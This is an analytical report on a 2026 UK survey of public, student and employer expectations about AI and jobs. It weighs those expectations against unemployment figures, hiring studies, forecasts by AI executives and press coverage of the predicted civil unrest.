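Even the 32% is not a forecast of job losses. A job can contain some tasks that AI does well and others that it does badly, and an employer may keep the worker for the latter. The UK government says exposure scores have not been extensively checked against what later happened to the jobs, and advises treating them as indicative. The Greater London Authority (2026) found that London's workforce is more exposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, than any other UK region's. It attributes this to the capital's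 concentration of knowledge-intensive work, but also warns that high exposure "does not automatically mean job losses".

Someone can believe that relatively few jobs are exposed to AI and still expect mass unemployment. They might think AI will affect only a third of jobs but eliminate most of those. Someone else might accept the IMF's 70% and expect hardly any losses, because they think AI will mostly help people work faster. Exposure roughly limits how many jobs AI could change, and the dispute over the 57% is about what employers will do within that limit.

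### Unemployment and vacancies in 2026

Unemployment is not rising, though it probably would be if AI had already destroyed far more jobs than it created. The rate was about 4.9% around the time of the survey, and it was still 4.9% in May to July, according to Xinhua's *Britain's unemployment rate at 4.9 pct in May-July* (2026). By July to September it was 4.6%. Vigar (2026) reported in *Labour Market Briefing* that the share of working-age people with a job rose slightly over the year, from 75.1% to 75.4%.

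The fall in unemployment may be smaller than it looks. The EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports a warning from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. In October the ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) described the labour market as "broadly flat in 2026", which is safer than calling it "improving".

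Other figures are weaker. Employers had 690,000 vacancies in August to October, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). Provisional figures show 34,000 fewer employees on payrolls in October than in September. The weaker demand for staff has not so far pushed up unemployment.

The pattern of job losses and falling vacancies does not suggest that AI is the main cause. Hospitality and retail lost 140,000 jobs in a year, and hospitality has relatively low exposure to AI. The fall in vacancies is concentrated in small businesses, which told the ONS that higher labour and operating costs were affecting their hiring. Small businesses are also the least likely to use AI. In ONS figures from July 2025, 14% of firms with five to nine employees had adopted it, compared with 36% of firms with 250 or more.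 If AI were the main cause of the hiring slump, large employers and office work should be suffering most.

These totals could still hide a smaller effect. If British employers behaved like those in the Forum's survey, AI would displace about 0.8% of jobs over five years, or roughly 46,000 a year among the 30.2 million employees on payrolls. The number of payrolled employees fell by 84,000 in the year to July for all reasons combined. Nobody could pick out a loss of 46,000 from totals that move this much, especially if AI was also creating jobs. The official figures are good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but they can't reliably show whether it has had any effect.

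### Whether AI has reduced hiring

To find a smaller effect, researchers compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. A UK government review of this work in January 2026 included a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that UK job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations and by 21% in less exposed ones. If adverts in the highly exposed occupations would also have fallen by 21% without AI, then AI explains at most 17 percentage points of the 38% fall.

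In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found 3.9% fewer job adverts in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI, a typical difference between occupations. The gap became statistically significant about seven months after the launch of ChatGPT and then widened, and was concentrated in well-paid work. This is roughly what one would expect if AI was responsible. But according to the government, adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, which fits a temporary shock better than a permanent loss of jobs.

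The government concluded that the evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. First, exposure is different from use. An occupation can score highly for exposure when hardly anyone in it has the software, and in mid-2025 only about one firm in five used AI or planned to. Second, many exposed occupations are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates, and central banks began raising rates in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab think this may explain the fall in hiring in the United States better than AI does. They found that the mix of occupations there was changing no faster than in earlier periods of new technology.

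A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoids the first problem because it follows workers and workplaces that actually used AI. It found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI intensively every day, and no change in how many jobs the workplaces created or cut. For the period it covers, this is stronger evidence than the comparisons of job adverts. The next section covers the evidence on junior posts, which is more worrying.

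None of these studies gives a total for Britain. The government's assessment does not estimate AI's net effect on UK jobs, and it lists the number of new jobs that might offset the losses as something that still needs measuring. Diana Johnson, the employment minister, said in a written answer quoted by PoliticsHome that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment.

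Estimates of productivity, the amount a worker produces in an hour, give a rough sense of how many jobs could go. The government cites economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, who in 2025 expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over a decade. If Britain produced no more than it would have without AI, employers could manage with 0.4% to 1.2% fewer workers each year, or about 120,000 to 360,000 of the employees now on payrolls. At the upper end, this would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in five years and roughly double the unemployment rate if none of the workers found other work.

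That calculation is deliberately harsh, and the OECD economists did not make it. Higher productivity normally makes goods cheaper and raises incomes, so people buy more and firms need staff to supply them. But the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. The same technology and productivity growth could lead to widespread unemployment or no net loss of jobs, depending on how much new demand appears and whether people or AI do the work to meet it.

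### How much the past can show about the forecast

The 57% were making a prediction about the future, and nearly all the evidence above describes the effects of much weaker AI. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents (programs that can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

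That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months. The Danish study, the Yale analysis and Klein Teeselink's paper all came out in 2025, so they cover a period when the best available agent would have failed at least 39 in 40 of these projects. They show that chatbots had little effect on total employment in their first few years. Almost no firm could hand whole projects to AI at the time, so the studies can't show what happens when firms can.

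The government's assessment has become dated for the same reason. In January it reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete in fields such as coding was doubling about every seven months. By November the research organisation METR, whose work the assessment had cited, put the doubling time for its largely software-based tasks at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

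The agent that scored 41.3% still failed on most of the projects, and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed only about 21%. A freelance project also comes with a brief and a definite end, while an employee's work includes finding out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes, so the score can't be read as the share of jobs AI can do. Firms also take time to reorganise around new tools. Unemployment could therefore stay low for several years after AI became able to do much paid work, and a low rate in 2026 would be a poor reason to dismiss the majority's fear.

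Optimists also rely on a longer history, in which new technology destroyed many occupations and people found work in new ones. This is good evidence that economies can adapt to machines that do some things better than people. People found new work because there was always something else they did better than the machines. If AI becomes able to do most of the new work as well, the precedent will be much less useful, and the closing words of the survey's "worse than a recession" answer describe the problem fairly accurately. Past employment figures cannot settle whether AI will get that far, or how soon, which is the main thing the 57% and the 17% disagree about.

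The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out five possible futures and leaves open whether AI will complement human labour or replace it. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to very fast progress that brings strong economic growth and widespread displacement of workers.

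The last scenario, which combines growth with displacement, would look different in future statistics from an ordinary recession, in which output and employment fall together. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, employment would fall while output held steady or grew, and job losses would be greatest in the firms that had adopted AI most heavily. If unemployment rose without those signs, the cause would more likely be an older one, such as high labour costs or weak demand.

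## More than half expect half of entry-level office jobs to go within five years

Opinium asked people how likely it was that AI would "eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within the next five years, describing these as typically office-based roles involving professional, managerial or administrative work. King's College London found that 56% of the public thought such losses likely and 24% unlikely.

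| Group | Very likely | Fairly likely | Fairly unlikely | Very unlikely | Don't know | Likely, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 17% | 39% | 19% | 5% | 21% | 70% |
| Young people | 18% | 39% | 21% | 8% | 14% | 66% |
| Students | 25% | 38% | 21% | 8% | 7% | 68% |
| Workers | 19% | 39% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 70% |
| Employers | 19% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 5% | 62% |

Students are the most likely to expect these losses, at 63%, mainly because so few of them are undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, students are about level with the public, and employers are the most doubtful. But students hold the view more firmly, with a quarter answering "very likely".

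The forecast seemed likely to 59% of employers, but only 37% said AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates. At least 22% therefore hold the first view but not the second. Their position is coherent if entry-level office jobs disappear while other work grows.

### Amodei's forecast and his second thoughts

Amodei made the forecast to Axios, an American news site, in May 2025. According to Fortune (2026), he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

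In its heading for the result, King's College London says loosely that most people "agree with" Amodei. The printed question doesn't name him, so respondents may not have known they were judging anybody's forecast. It also leaves out the rise in unemployment, and it asks whether AI "will" eliminate the jobs, where Amodei said it could. His five years end in May 2030, but five years from the survey end in April 2031, so someone who expected the jobs to go in early 2031 would count as agreeing with him even though that is after his deadline.

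On 5 May 2026, six days after Opinium finished its interviews, Amodei changed his account of what automation would do. At a press briefing in New York, he turned to the Jevons paradox, according to Fortune (2026). The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. The same argument for office work is that AI makes each worker's output cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms may need as many people as before.

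Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Klein Teeselink, the King's economist, gave an example in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. If AI halves the time a piece of research takes, competition will roughly halve its price. Researchers as a group keep their jobs only if customers then buy at least twice as much. When assembly lines cut the price of cars, buyers responded like this and the industry hired more people. Klein Teeselink added that economists know little about which jobs have this kind of demand.

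Even where demand grows enough, the new work could go to experienced staff, which seems to be why Amodei has kept some of his earlier concern. According to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, a summary of his new position, he cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that new jobs may come later than the job losses, especially for entry-level office workers.

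Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further and said he was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs by then than he had expected. In July, Fortune reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment caused by AI.

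*Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) discusses the change of tone alongside the two companies' plans to sell shares to the public. A company planning a share sale has a reason to sound less alarming. But AI companies also had a reason to sound alarming in 2025, because saying a product could replace half of all office juniors implied that it was very capable. The earlier warnings and the later, milder statements are both weak evidence, and hiring data are a better test.

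King's College London mentioned the revision in its report, and Duffy mentioned it in the release, but the respondents could not have known about it.

### Expectations for the next three years

A second question asked what proportion of entry-level roles people expected AI to replace over the next three years. Employers answered about their own organisation.

| Entry-level roles replaced within three years | The public | Workers | Students | Employers (own organisation) |
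|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 7% | 3% | 13% |
| 1–10% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 29% |
| 11–25% | 31% | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| 26–50% | 29% | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| 51–75% | 11% | 11% | 16% | 6% |
| 76–100% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| **More than a quarter** | **44%** | **45%** | **62%** | **26%** |

Among the public, 44% expect AI to eliminate more than a quarter of these jobs within three years, but 56% think it will probably eliminate half within five. At a steady pace, losing half in five years would mean losing 30% in three. So at least 12% of the public must either expect the losses to speed up or have answered "likely" without a timetable in mind. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because agreeing that a stated outcome is likely takes less thought than choosing a number.

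The two questions also cover different jobs. The three-year question was about any role for beginners, recent graduates or career changers, which would include trainee chefs as well as trainee accountants. It seems to have had no "don't know" option, since the published answers add up to about 100% without one. On the five-year question, 21% of the public chose "don't know", and many of them presumably guessed on the three-year question.

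The employers' figure for their own firms, 26%, is much lower than their 59% for the whole economy. They may know more about their own firms than respondents know about entry-level work in general, or they may think disruption will affect other companies rather than their own. The questions cover different timescales, types of job and groups of workers, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

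The public and employers name much the same group as most at risk from AI. When Opinium asked the public which workers were most at risk, 38% named junior and entry-level workers in professional roles, compared with 28% for middle managers and experienced professionals, 12% for senior managers and 5% for skilled manual workers such as plumbers. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, asked employers who expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year which jobs would go, and 62% said clerical jobs or junior managerial, professional and administrative ones.

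Six in ten students agree that AI will have made the job market "much tougher" for current students by the time they graduate, and 14% disagree.

### The fall in junior vacancies

Nearly half of the public (48%) believe advertised entry-level vacancies have fallen since 2022, while 9% think they have risen, 12% think they have stayed about the same and 31% don't know. The correct answer, according to the report, is "decreased by around 30%", which 21% of the public and 27% of students chose. The release calls the public's sense of the decline "reasonably accurate", which is fair for the direction but overstates how well people judged the size.

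The correct answer comes from two job-search websites. In June 2025 Adzuna reported that entry-level vacancies had fallen 32% since the launch of ChatGPT, and Indeed reported that adverts for graduate jobs in mid-June were down 33% from a year earlier. Decision Marketing's *Entry-level jobs plummet as UK businesses turn to AI* reports that Adzuna counted graduate roles, apprenticeships, internships and junior posts that need no degree. Indeed counted only jobs for recent graduates. ChatGPT was a year and a half old at the start of Indeed's comparison, so a fall of a third after that needs some further explanation, such as better AI, slow adoption or a worse economy.

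Roughly half of the 32% fall in entry-level adverts that Adzuna found appears to be part of a general decline in vacancies. Decision Marketing reports that entry-level posts went from nearly 30% of all vacancies to a quarter. Suppose there were 100 adverts at the start, 29 of them entry-level. A fall of 32% would leave about 20, and if those were a quarter of the new total, that total would be about 79. The other adverts would have fallen from 71 to 59, or by about 17%. This estimate is approximate because the published shares are rounded.

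The starting date also makes a large difference. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025) reports that online adverts for all jobs fell by 31% between spring 2022 and spring 2025, nearly the same as Adzuna's 32% for junior jobs. The longer period includes the summer of 2022, when firms had far more vacancies than usual after the pandemic.

Few people blame AI alone. Opinium told respondents that entry-level vacancies had fallen by around a third and asked what had contributed most.

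| Main cause | The public | Young people | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combination of all of these | 31% | 21% | 20% |
| Rising employment costs, such as National Insurance | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| A weak economy | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| AI tools replacing junior employees | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Graduates less prepared for work | 5% | 10% | 12% |

So most people who expect AI to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs do not think it is the main reason for the decline so far. James Neave, Adzuna's head of data science, told Decision Marketing that cutting entry-level hiring improves efficiency, but in comments carried by Carrier Management (2025) he also pointed to inflation, difficult economic conditions and low business confidence as causes. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* adds higher interest rates, cautious households and the rising cost of employing people.

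### British studies of hiring

Comparing hiring in jobs more and less exposed to AI controls for causes that reduce it equally in both groups, such as a general loss of confidence, but not for causes that reduce it more in the exposed jobs.

Klein Teeselink made this comparison for firms as well as occupations. Using ratings of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, he scored each occupation by its share of such tasks and each firm by the average score of its staff. His data were millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to the opinion website Comment Central. More and less exposed firms followed similar paths before ChatGPT and gradually diverged afterwards. Highly exposed firms ended up with 4.5% fewer staff on average, and 5.8% fewer in junior roles. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to post a new vacancy, according to *Generative AI*,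 an article by Egan (2026) on the Bank of England's staff blog.

"Junior" must have a broad meaning in this study. If junior staff accounted for nearly all of a 4.5% fall while their own numbers fell by only 5.8%, they would have to make up more than three-quarters of the workforce. The two averages may not combine that neatly, but the junior group probably includes many people well past their first job.

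Higher employment costs do not explain these results well. A rise in payroll taxes or the minimum wage should matter most in low-paid work, but Klein Teeselink found the gap between more and less exposed firms in high-wage industries and almost none in low-wage ones. Interest rates are harder to rule out because, as Egan notes, exposed occupations may suffer more in any slowdown.

Klein Teeselink told Singh that uncertainty could explain the whole effect. Managers may be holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need the staff in a few years, not because AI has already taken over the work. If so, some of the decline is a response to forecasts like Amodei's, and hiring could recover if those forecasts prove wrong.

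His later work with Daniel Carey of the AI Objectives Institute, a research non-profit, gives this idea some support. They analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries and found that adverts for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by an average of 6.1% (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection. Employers who expect to need fewer people later have more reason to avoid hiring now if dismissing staff would be difficult.

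Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that wages tend to rise when AI takes over the routine part of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, because the remaining work needs more expertise. When AI can do the difficult part, wages tend to fall because more people can do what is left. They put junior software engineers in the second category.

Two other British estimates show how much the method affects the result. Egan found that new online vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations had dropped by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. Henseke and colleagues, in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), estimated that job postings in mid-2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring had followed its pre-ChatGPT pattern. Egan's figure includes the general slump, while Henseke and colleagues tried to isolate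 the change since ChatGPT. Egan concludes that AI is probably amplifying a slowdown in youth hiring that has other causes, since young and inexperienced workers suffer most in ordinary downturns too.

### American workers aged 22 to 25

The largest and most recent estimate comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group by age.

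Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has widened. There is no comparable gap among older workers, even in the same occupations.

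Employment among young Americans as a whole was only 1.9% lower, because growth in the less exposed jobs offset most of the decline. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs opened because employers hired fewer young people into the exposed ones, not because they dismissed more. Departures fell in both groups, and basic pay hardly changed.

After the first version of the study appeared in 2025, critics offered rival explanations, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, first without and then with adjustments for other differences between the occupations. The margins below are 1.96 times their standard errors.

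| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms made only a little, so overhiring in Silicon Valley is not the main cause. The interest-rate result is less decisive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence that they were not the cause.

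Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates. Or AI may do best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. The figures are consistent with both explanations, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

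Another result does suggest that AI is a cause. The researchers used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers fell in the first group but did not fall consistently in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously explain that difference.

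The 19% probably overstates the national gap. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms and have more exposed jobs. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed groups, while the American Community Survey, a large official survey, shows 2.2 points with a range that includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

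### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home became common only a few years before ChatGPT was released, and largely in the same jobs that are exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. They say that beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues and that managers find it harder to train and supervise them from a distance, so remote firms prefer to hire people who already know the job.

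Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Taken alone, either an occupation's exposure to AI or its suitability for remote work predicts a fall in the junior share of hires. On either measure, moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above it goes with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they included both measures in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

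AI exposure and suitability for remote work are hard to separate as causes because they rank occupations in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Financial analysts score high on both measures and carpenters score low on both, so separating the causes depends on exceptions such as receptionists and bank tellers, whose work is exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers did worse in the more exposed jobs even among occupations that can't be done remotely, which remote work alone can't explain. When they tried to replicate Lambert and Schindler's method with the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

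Lambert and Schindler's data include Britain, which is an advantage. They also found that firms and regions whose adverts offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors. But their data stop in 2025, and the American gap kept widening into 2026. Remote work is probably part of the explanation for Britain, and any estimate that ignores it is likely to overstate AI's effect.

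In either account, a weak economy cannot fully explain the fall in entry-level hiring, because an ordinary slump would have reduced senior hiring too. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that entry-level hires in the four countries were 14% to 29% below their 2019 level, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above it.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, uses the résumés of 62 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It identifies firms introducing AI by their adverts for staff to integrate it, rather than relying on exposure scores, and finds that junior employment at those firms fell sharply after adoption. This is closer to what Amodei predicted, but firms choose when to adopt AI, and those already planning to cut junior staff may be the keenest to adopt it.

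City AM's *Goldman* reports that a Goldman Sachs analysis found the effects of AI in Britain concentrated in a fairly narrow group of industries and workers, with junior office staff the worst affected. The bank's findings do not suggest that AI caused the wider slowdown in the UK labour market.

### How far the evidence is from half

None of these estimates is close to 50%. The British studies suggest declines of about 4% to 6% in exposed jobs or firms, compared with less exposed ones or with earlier trends. The American gap is 19%, and it applies only to young workers in the more exposed occupations.

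The American gap grew by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, when Amodei's five years end, and 40% in April 2031, when the survey's five years end. Even the largest estimate, with the whole gap attributed to AI, would therefore fall short of the forecast half. But AI is improving much faster than when the first of these data were collected, and a projection at a constant rate would miss any acceleration.

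Half the jobs could also disappear without many redundancies. People usually stay in entry-level posts for only a few years. If they typically stay for three years and employers halve their recruitment, the number of people in these posts will halve within three years, even if nobody is dismissed. The people affected would be school-leavers and graduates who were never hired, so the damage would appear in youth unemployment figures before redundancy figures. Employers would need to cut junior hiring by far more than any of these studies has attributed to AI, but the American researchers observed the same mechanism.

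Klein Teeselink worries about the longer term. Juniors traditionally accept tedious work and modest pay in return for learning the trade, and he told Singh that the supply of future experts runs out if AI does the tedious work.

### Degrees and vocational careers

When Opinium asked students to imagine choosing their first degree again, "thinking about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) across society", their answers showed that they had not turned against university.

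| | Students | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| The same degree | 48% | 44% |
| A different degree | 30% | 28% |
| Would not go to university | 12% | 13% |
| Don't know | 9% | 15% |

The release presents the 30% who would switch as responding to the growth of AI. The graduates' answers make this doubtful. Many of them finished studying long before ChatGPT and already have careers, but they are about as likely as students to want a different subject or no degree at all. Many people regret their choice of degree for reasons unrelated to technology. To isolate the effect of AI, Opinium would have had to ask a similar group the same question without mentioning AI.

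Students' actions are better evidence of concern. Four in ten say they have looked for work or roles that they think AI is less likely to affect, compared with 21% of workers. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 29% have encouraged a child to consider a safer career, and 16% have discouraged one from a career or subject because AI might replace it.

The public chose vocational careers "like plumbing or construction" over university and graduate ones by 54% to 19%, while students split evenly, 43% to 43%.

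The release's figures for this result, 49% of the public and 67% of employers, come from the milder question about alternatives to university, such as apprenticeships.

| Group | Young people should prioritise vocational careers | Alternatives to university may be more effective |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 54% | 49% |
| Young people | 43% | 44% |
| Students | 43% | 53% |
| Employers | 52% | 67% |

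The mistake makes employers appear 18 points more enthusiastic about vocational careers than the public. On the question that the release describes, they are 2 points less enthusiastic, a difference that chance could easily produce. The statement that apprenticeships may prepare people better is also much easier to accept, since an employer can believe it without wanting most school-leavers to become plumbers.

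Employers also think highly of degrees. Despite AI, 59% say university is still the best route to a successful career. Since 52% chose vocational careers, at least 11% of employers must have given both answers. A further question found that 70% agree university remains worthwhile if graduates gain AI skills. Students have mixed feelings too. While 54% call university the best route, 50% agree that AI has made the cost and debt harder to justify.

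The evidence on jobs supports the public's advice about plumbing and construction better than it supports avoiding university in general. Building trades have low exposure to AI, and in the American data young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs, and the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. A school-leaver who skips university to become a bookkeeping clerk or a receptionist would avoid the debt but still face the risk from AI.

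## One in five expect AI job losses to cause civil unrest

Opinium asked people which, if any, of three statements about how quickly AI will change employment was closest to their view. Among the public, 22% chose "AI will eliminate jobs so fast it will cause civil unrest". Another 31% thought AI will eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause unrest, and 16% thought new jobs will appear fast enough for society to adapt without major disruption. The other 31% didn't know.

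| Group | Job losses fast enough to cause unrest | Job losses, but not that fast | New jobs let society adapt | Don't know | Unrest, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 22% | 31% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| Young people | 28% | 34% | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Students | 34% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 37% |
| Workers | 23% | 32% | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| Employers | 10% | 44% | 35% | 10% | 11% |

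People who expect unrest are a minority in every group. Among the public, 47% chose one of the two statements in which unrest doesn't happen, more than twice the share who expect it.

Students were 12 points more likely than the public to expect unrest (34% against 22%), but more than half of that gap arises because more students gave an opinion (91% against 69%). Among people who gave an opinion, 37% of students and 32% of the public expected unrest. The remaining gap of 5 or 6 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, before allowing for weighting. Students are probably a little more inclined than the public to expect unrest, but the evidence is weak.

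Students with an opinion are also slightly more likely than the public to think society will adapt (26% against 23%). They are less likely to choose the middle statement, that AI will eliminate jobs without causing unrest (36% against 45%). So students are more divided than the public, which isn't clear from the headline figure of "a third".

The figure for employers is low for a different reason. Nearly all of them gave an opinion, but only about one in nine of those who did expects unrest.

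### What respondents had to decide for themselves

Opinium did not define "civil unrest", so respondents might have pictured anything from strikes or peaceful marches to a week of rioting. *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth's study of spending cuts in Europe, uses a very broad definition that includes any peaceful anti-government gathering of 100 or more people, along with riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted coups. A single rally outside Parliament about AI redundancies would count under that definition, so 22% would seem low, but it would be high if respondents had in mind riots in several cities.

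Like the question about net jobs, this one had no date.

The 22% is the share of people who expect unrest, not the probability that it will happen. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance of unrest would probably choose one of the other statements, because unrest is still the less likely outcome. If everyone in Britain held that view, the survey might find almost nobody expecting unrest, even though they all thought the risk was serious.

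Two of the three statements mentioned civil unrest, so the question itself introduced the idea to people who had never connected AI with disorder. An open question about the likely effects of AI job losses would almost certainly have produced fewer mentions of unrest. The 22% measures how many people find unrest the most plausible of three outcomes when a pollster suggests it, rather than how many already had it in mind.

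The survey offered only one cause of unrest, the speed of job losses, so no statement fitted someone who expects unrest because AI will make the rich richer. Opinium separately asked whether AI will lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society", and 51% of the public, 59% of students and 60% of employers agreed. Ipsos had asked US adults in January, and 55% agreed. Of the British groups, employers were the most likely to expect a more divided society and the least likely to expect unrest. At least half of all employers must expect a more divided society without expecting unrest.

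### How the wording changes the number who expect job losses

Adding the two statements about job losses gives the share of each group who think AI will eliminate jobs, with or without unrest. For some groups, this is very different from the share who said on the earlier question that AI will eliminate "far more" jobs than it creates.

| Group | Either job-loss statement on the unrest question | "Far more" jobs eliminated than created | Difference |
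|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 54% | 37% | +17 |
| Students | 67% | 55% | +12 |
| Young people | 62% | 56% | +6 |
| Workers | 55% | 54% | +1 |
| The public | 53% | 57% | −4 |

The unrest question's statements about AI eliminating jobs are easier to accept than the earlier statement, which required a large net loss of jobs and widespread unemployment. AI could eliminate jobs even if it created twice as many. The optimistic answer to the unrest question is also harder to accept than the earlier one, because the new jobs have to arrive quickly and the disruption has to be small. An employer who expects a difficult few years followed by a full recovery could sensibly choose "as many or more" jobs on the earlier question and "not fast enough to cause civil unrest" on this one.

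The public's answers hardly changed with the wording. Among those who gave an opinion, 77% chose a job-loss answer on both questions, and the 4-point fall in the table is due to more people answering "don't know". The wording mattered most in the groups with the most optimists, presumably because optimists could accept that AI will eliminate jobs but not that it will cause mass unemployment.

Most people who expect AI to cause widespread unemployment do not expect civil unrest. Since 57% of the public expect far more jobs to be lost than created and only 22% expect unrest, at least 35% must expect the job losses but not the unrest. That is at least three in five of those who expect the losses.

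### How the press retold the figure

King's College London was the first to simplify the finding. It opened its release by saying that one in five think AI "will create civil unrest", without mentioning job losses, although it gave the full condition further down. The subtitle of a shorter notice on its website, *Public have more fear than hope on AI*, also leaves out job losses.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* followed the release's opening in leaving out the job losses. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reported that one in five think AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause unrest. The difference matters because AI could cause disorder in other ways, such as through a faked video of a crime, and the 22% were not asked about any of them.

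The Register, a technology news site, and Euronews both kept the condition but weakened the prediction. In The Register, Page (2026), in *1 in 5 Brits think AI layoffs could trigger civil unrest*, wrote that job losses "could" cause unrest. For Euronews, Desmarais, in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reported that one in five believe widespread unemployment "could" lead to unrest. The respondents had chosen "will", so both articles make them sound more cautious than the statement they picked. The articles also understate how many people see some risk, because far more than 22% would probably accept that job losses could cause unrest. Page also added "possibly riots", which is one reading of a term that Opinium left open.

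The largest error is in The Independent's headline, *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* (2026). A majority do expect widespread unemployment, but 22% expect civil unrest, as the article itself correctly reports.

Two trade publications changed the meaning in other ways. *AI job displacement risks civil unrest, UK study warns* (Lomax, 2026) presented the respondents' opinion as a warning from the researchers, who had not estimated the risk. Intelligent Insurer's *One fifth of British public think AI fears will spark civil unrest* (2026) gave fear of AI as the cause of the unrest, but the survey statement was about actual job losses.

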